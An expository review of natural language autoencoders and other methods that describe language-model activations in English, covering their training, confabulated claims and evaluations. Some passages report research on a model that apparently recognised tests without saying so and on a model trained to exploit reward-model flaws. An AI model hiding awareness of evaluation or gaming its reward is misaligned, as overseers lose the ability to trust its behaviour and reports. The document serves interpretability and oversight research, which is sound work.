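A description in words can leave out whatever an activation doesn't determine, whereas a decoder that draws a picture has to fill in every pixel. Researchers have therefore trained language models to describe activations in ordinary English, so far mostly activations from other language models. The descriptions can include things that nobody thought to label, but they often contain confabulations, specific claims that the input doesn't support.

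### Earlier methods

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs little or no training. Researchers take an activation from one run of a language model, insert it into a second run whose prompt asks for a description, and let the model continue the text. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about an activation, such as which language the text that produced it is in. Training them requires activations for which researchers already know the answers. An oracle may also guess a plausible answer from the question instead of reading it from the activation.

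### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a method that needs neither questions nor labelled activations in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the paper in May 2026. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has the same overall design as an SAE, but uses a passage of text instead of a list of features.

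The encoder, called the verbalizer, is a copy of the language model under study. It receives a prompt to describe a vector, and the activation replaces the embedding of a special token in that prompt. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets of text. The decoder, called the reconstructor, is another copy of the model, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It receives the description but not the activation, and a learned linear map turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

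Training minimises the reconstruction error,

*L* = average of |*a* − *â*|²,

where *a* is the activation, scaled to length 1, and *â* is the reconstruction. To make the error easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of |*a* − *m*|²),

where *m* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned *m* would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For example, if activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from *m* and 0.15 from their reconstructions, the FVE is 0.7.

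The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through the choice of words. For the open models, the researchers sample several descriptions of the same activation and make the ones with the smallest reconstruction errors more likely.

An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense, since the model has never received an activation from a middle layer as an input token. Training therefore starts with a supervised phase, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads many pieces of text and summarizes what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This phase gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

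The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The final version also penalises the verbalizer for straying too far from its starting style. To check for a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

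### What the descriptions get right and wrong

The descriptions often capture what a text is about and sometimes what it only implies, such as a user's occupation. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. The researchers therefore looked for faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

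The descriptions are less reliable about details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text didn't mention. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check claims against the text, claims about the theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes. In the Korean example, the theme may be real input context, while the source's name is typical context that the verbalizer added.

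In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the problem by having a language model split each description into claims and label each one as supported by the text, contradicted by it or unsupported. In NLAs that Anthropic had released for four open models, between 76 and 93 percent of the claims were contradicted or unsupported. But a separate judge that saw only the description picked the text's real continuation from ten candidates 97 to 99 percent of the time. The description's theme alone may rule out the other nine, even if most of its claims are wrong.

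The two groups found different effects of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three smaller open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Both findings could be correct, since the groups used different models and judges. Neither finding is evidence that better reconstruction makes the descriptions more truthful.

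The measure compares claims with the input text, so it can't show whether a claim about the model's plans or beliefs is correct.

### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

One way to test a claim about a plan is to change the plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The model usually completed the second line with "rabbit", and the description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the results, Δ, as a steering vector:

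*a*′ = *a* + α |*a*| Δ / |Δ|.

Using the difference between the two reconstructions should cancel much of the error they share. At strengths α of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One result was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the success rate at roughly 50 percent, and some completions were odd or partly incoherent.

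This is evidence that the model uses the direction, but not that the direction isolates "rabbit". The edit changed the animal, its food and a rhyme word together, and the researchers did not report what else changed in the model. The edit might also just have made the word "mouse" more likely, whether or not the model had a plan.

A second experiment addresses that possibility. The prompt asked Claude for an odd number but also contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and steered Claude with the difference between the activations rebuilt from the two versions. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did, even though the edit didn't name any number. However, Claude's original tendency to give even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and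 the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### What a good reconstruction proves

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a description is sufficient to identify an activation, rather than whether it is true. Their example is an activation that occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". A description might include the explanation that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If those words are enough to identify the activation, deleting the explanation doesn't make the reconstruction worse. Replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, makes the reconstruction worse only if the new wording moves it further from the original activation. Changing the activation and observing what the model does could distinguish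 the true explanation from the false one.

A false claim can give a lower reconstruction loss than no claim. Suppose a text mentions a king, which adds a vector to the activation, and that the vectors for all names have length 1. A description that leaves out the king has a squared error of 1 for this part. If the vector for another king of the same dynasty has a cosine of 0.8 with the correct one, naming that king instead reduces the error to 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. Naming an unrelated person, whose vector has a cosine of 0 with the correct one, raises it to 2.

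This fits what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found when they deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction most, followed by false claims related to the text, then unrelated ones. These differences were noisy, so the reconstruction error is at best a weak check on an individual claim.

In October 2026, Denamganaï tested the distinction directly in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, using a released NLA for the language model Qwen2.5-7B. In the identification test, the reconstructor turned each description into a vector. Out of 40 activations, the one described was closest to that vector in 95.0 percent of cases, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing. Denamganaï then had a language model falsify one claim in each description, for instance by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The altered descriptions still identified the right activation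 in 94.9 percent of cases.

The other test compared the original description with the falsified one. The original gave the closer reconstruction in 60.2 percent of comparisons, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. With 35 conversations, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 47 to 73 percent, so the result is compatible with guessing.

The geometry explains how both results can hold. The reconstructions were already about 22 degrees from the true activations, and changing one token moved them by only 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. Someone who is 22 kilometres from a town and walks 1.6 kilometres at right angles to the road there ends up √(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 kilometres away. A false claim increased the error by about 0.06 degrees on average, while using the description of a different activation increased it by about 24 degrees. Light paraphrases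 that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, so the reconstructor was more sensitive to rewording than to a false claim.

The 60.2 percent figure may understate how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones, because Denamganaï assumes that the original description is true. Lek and colleagues found that 93 percent of the claims from Anthropic's released NLA for the same model were unsupported or contradicted, although they used other texts. Both versions may therefore have been false in many of the comparisons. If only a fifth of the original claims were true, even a reconstructor that always did better with a true claim than a false one would score only 60 percent, assuming chance decided the other comparisons. To settle this, researchers would have to check the original claims first and falsify only the true ones.

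Lek and colleagues' results also suggest that the descriptions carry more detail than the comparison with falsified versions implies. They took pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked a judge to use a description to say who lent the book. The descriptions became better at distinguishing such texts during training. After the first few hundred updates, the correct answer was typically about 3 to 11 times as probable given the right description as given the description of the other text. This test measures whether descriptions of different texts differ in useful ways, so each description could still contain many false claims.

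Claims about what a model believes are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't write so. They described 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any description mentioned an evaluation. This happened in 4 percent of ordinary coding transcripts and in more than 5 percent of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its output. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it unchanged, and steering the model toward or away from awareness of being tested changed it in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation representing only artificial-looking prompts would respond the same way. The experiments support the claim that something in the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but they don't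 establish that it is a belief about being tested.

### Training for fewer false claims

In September 2026, Lek and colleagues proposed a different training signal, called Flow-NLA. They note that squared error rewards a description only for what it reveals about the *average* of the activations it fits. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). A description that means "horizontal" rules out half of these, but the average of the remaining two is still (0, 0), so the best reconstruction of length 1 has an expected squared error of 2, the same as without the description.

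Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor must remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to identify which one it came from. The verbalizer's reward depends on how well the reconstructor removes the noise, combined over many noise levels. The verbalizer can therefore earn a reward for narrowing down the possible activations even when their average stays the same.

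Lek and colleagues compared the two methods on three models. All figures are percentages.

| Model | False or unsupported claims, original method | False or unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Correct continuation, original method | Correct continuation, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7 | 71.9 | 97.6 | 96.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8 | 60.8 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3 | 72.8 | 96.0 | 95.4 |

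Flow-NLA reduced the share of false or unsupported claims on every model while keeping most of the usefulness. But most claims still lacked support, and the new reward doesn't check claims against the text either. Lek and colleagues also note that the setups differed in ways that make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the reward.

Bazzani and Mossing, in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), rewarded true claims directly. Mossing had also worked on the original NLA. The two trained an NLA on the language model Qwen3-8B for 500 steps, then for another 50 with an additional reward. To set this reward, Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the text and with several continuations that Qwen3-8B might write, giving high scores for specific correct claims and low scores for false ones.

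This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. Bazzani and Mossing had earlier tried penalising false claims throughout training, but the descriptions became vague. For a notice about a Korean language programme that offered Cornell gift cards, the ordinary NLA's description included false connections to Berkeley and Loyola. The version trained against false claims from the start mentioned only an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". It had fewer errors partly because it made fewer specific claims. The judge did not assess claims about the model's inner state for either version, so the added reward gives no direct reason to trust those claims more.

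The same experiments provide further evidence that better reconstructions do not always come with more useful descriptions. Results on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model had solved mathematics problems and when a book was written. This may be because such information takes up space in the description but contributes little to the reconstruction.

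### Do descriptions add anything to the input text?

An entirely true description may still contain only what a reader could learn from the input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026; first released in September 2025) tested this on Patchscopes and on LIT, a method that trains a model to answer questions about activations. The paper defines privileged information as what one can learn from a model's internal state but not from prompting the model.

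They used questions about facts, such as the currency of a country named in the text. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the text and the question, but no activation. This baseline is similar in purpose to the word-only control for pictures. With Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline and LIT both answered 64 percent of the questions correctly, averaged over six kinds of facts, and Patchscopes answered 38 percent. With Ministral 8B, the averages were 68 percent for the baseline, 61 percent for LIT and 27 percent for Patchscopes. These tests provide no evidence that the methods extract more than the model can work out from the input text.

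Li and colleagues also created cases in which the verbalizer had information that the model under study lacked. The verbalizer often used this information in its answers, much as an image decoder can add a typical street to a car.

These tests did not include NLAs, but one of Anthropic's experiments raises the same issue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score answers during training. Its training data had included documents about an invented Oxford study of such flaws. The NLA's descriptions sometimes named this study, although the NLA's training data never mentioned it. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the same model, so the name could have come from that model's training rather than from the activation. The activation still seems to have affected the descriptions,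 because an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned particular flaws but not reward models.

Bazzani and Mossing tested for information that a model represents but cannot readily report. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. It usually guessed more accurately from NLA descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. But much of this information was in the text, since the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 extracted it far better from the text alone. The NLA may have recovered information that Qwen3-8B represented but could not report, or training may have taught the verbalizer to draw the inference. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and other methods were no better than the transcript alone for predicting how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour.

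Another approach is to describe a vector that doesn't come from any text. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, added and subtracted activations for single words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and checked whether the description named the expected word, here "queen". With activations taken at the words themselves, the description named the expected word in 80 to 87 percent of cases across four models and almost never named the subtracted word. The verbalizer may still rely on its own associations, but the result clearly depends on the vector's direction, not only on which words went into it.

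### Testing for a single concept

An NLA is meant to describe the whole activation, so its description may not mention the one concept a researcher wants to know about. If it doesn't, the concept may be absent from the activation, or other content may have been more useful for the reconstruction. A more focused method starts with a list of candidate concepts and scores each one against the activation.

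Describing an activation in words is difficult when the concept takes more than one word. Existing methods can estimate which single tokens an activation makes more likely in later output. Suppose a prompt asks for the name of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", the model presumably has to identify a black hole along the way. A single-token method finds "black", which could also be part of "black coffee".

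*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, August 2026) presents a method for such cases called Concept Lens. It first uses tokens like "black" and the original prompt to generate candidates such as "black hole". It then places each candidate in a fixed prompt with an instruction to remember the concept, followed by the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." The activations on that sentence, minus their usual values, give a vector for the candidate. Finally, it ranks the candidates and all single tokens by how well their vectors match the original activation.

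Gong and colleagues tested Concept Lens on five language models, using 2,400 prompts that each had a hidden intermediate concept. It ranked the intended concept among the top ten for 36.6 or 54.5 percent of prompts, depending on which single-token method it started from. An earlier method that uses a predefined list of concepts did so for 21.7 percent. A prompt counted as a success if the concept reached the top ten in any of several middle layers.

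The main difficulty was generating the right candidate. When the researchers added the correct concept to the list, it ranked in the top ten for 80 to 99 percent of prompts, depending on the model and the single-token method. It is also important to distinguish generating candidates from ranking them. The model can often guess "black hole" from the prompt, so the evidence about the activation comes from the concept's rank, and its appearance on the list adds little.

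Gong and colleagues also replaced one concept's vector with another's, and the models' answers shifted toward those associated with the replacement. This suggests that the models use the concepts, but not that the vectors isolate them. A high rank is even weaker evidence, because a vector for "black hole" may match an activation that represents gravity or astronomy in general.

Concept Lens scores each candidate separately, so researchers can use it to compare two concepts that differ in one detail. Reconstructing an activation from a whole description handles such comparisons poorly. For example, researchers could give a model a story about a car in a kitchen, then score "car in a kitchen" and "car on a street" against the activation at a later mention of the car. They would have to supply both candidates themselves and repeat the test with the car on a street, in case "car on a street"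 scores higher whatever the story. If the candidate that matched the story scored higher both times, that would be evidence that the activation contains information about this particular car's surroundings.
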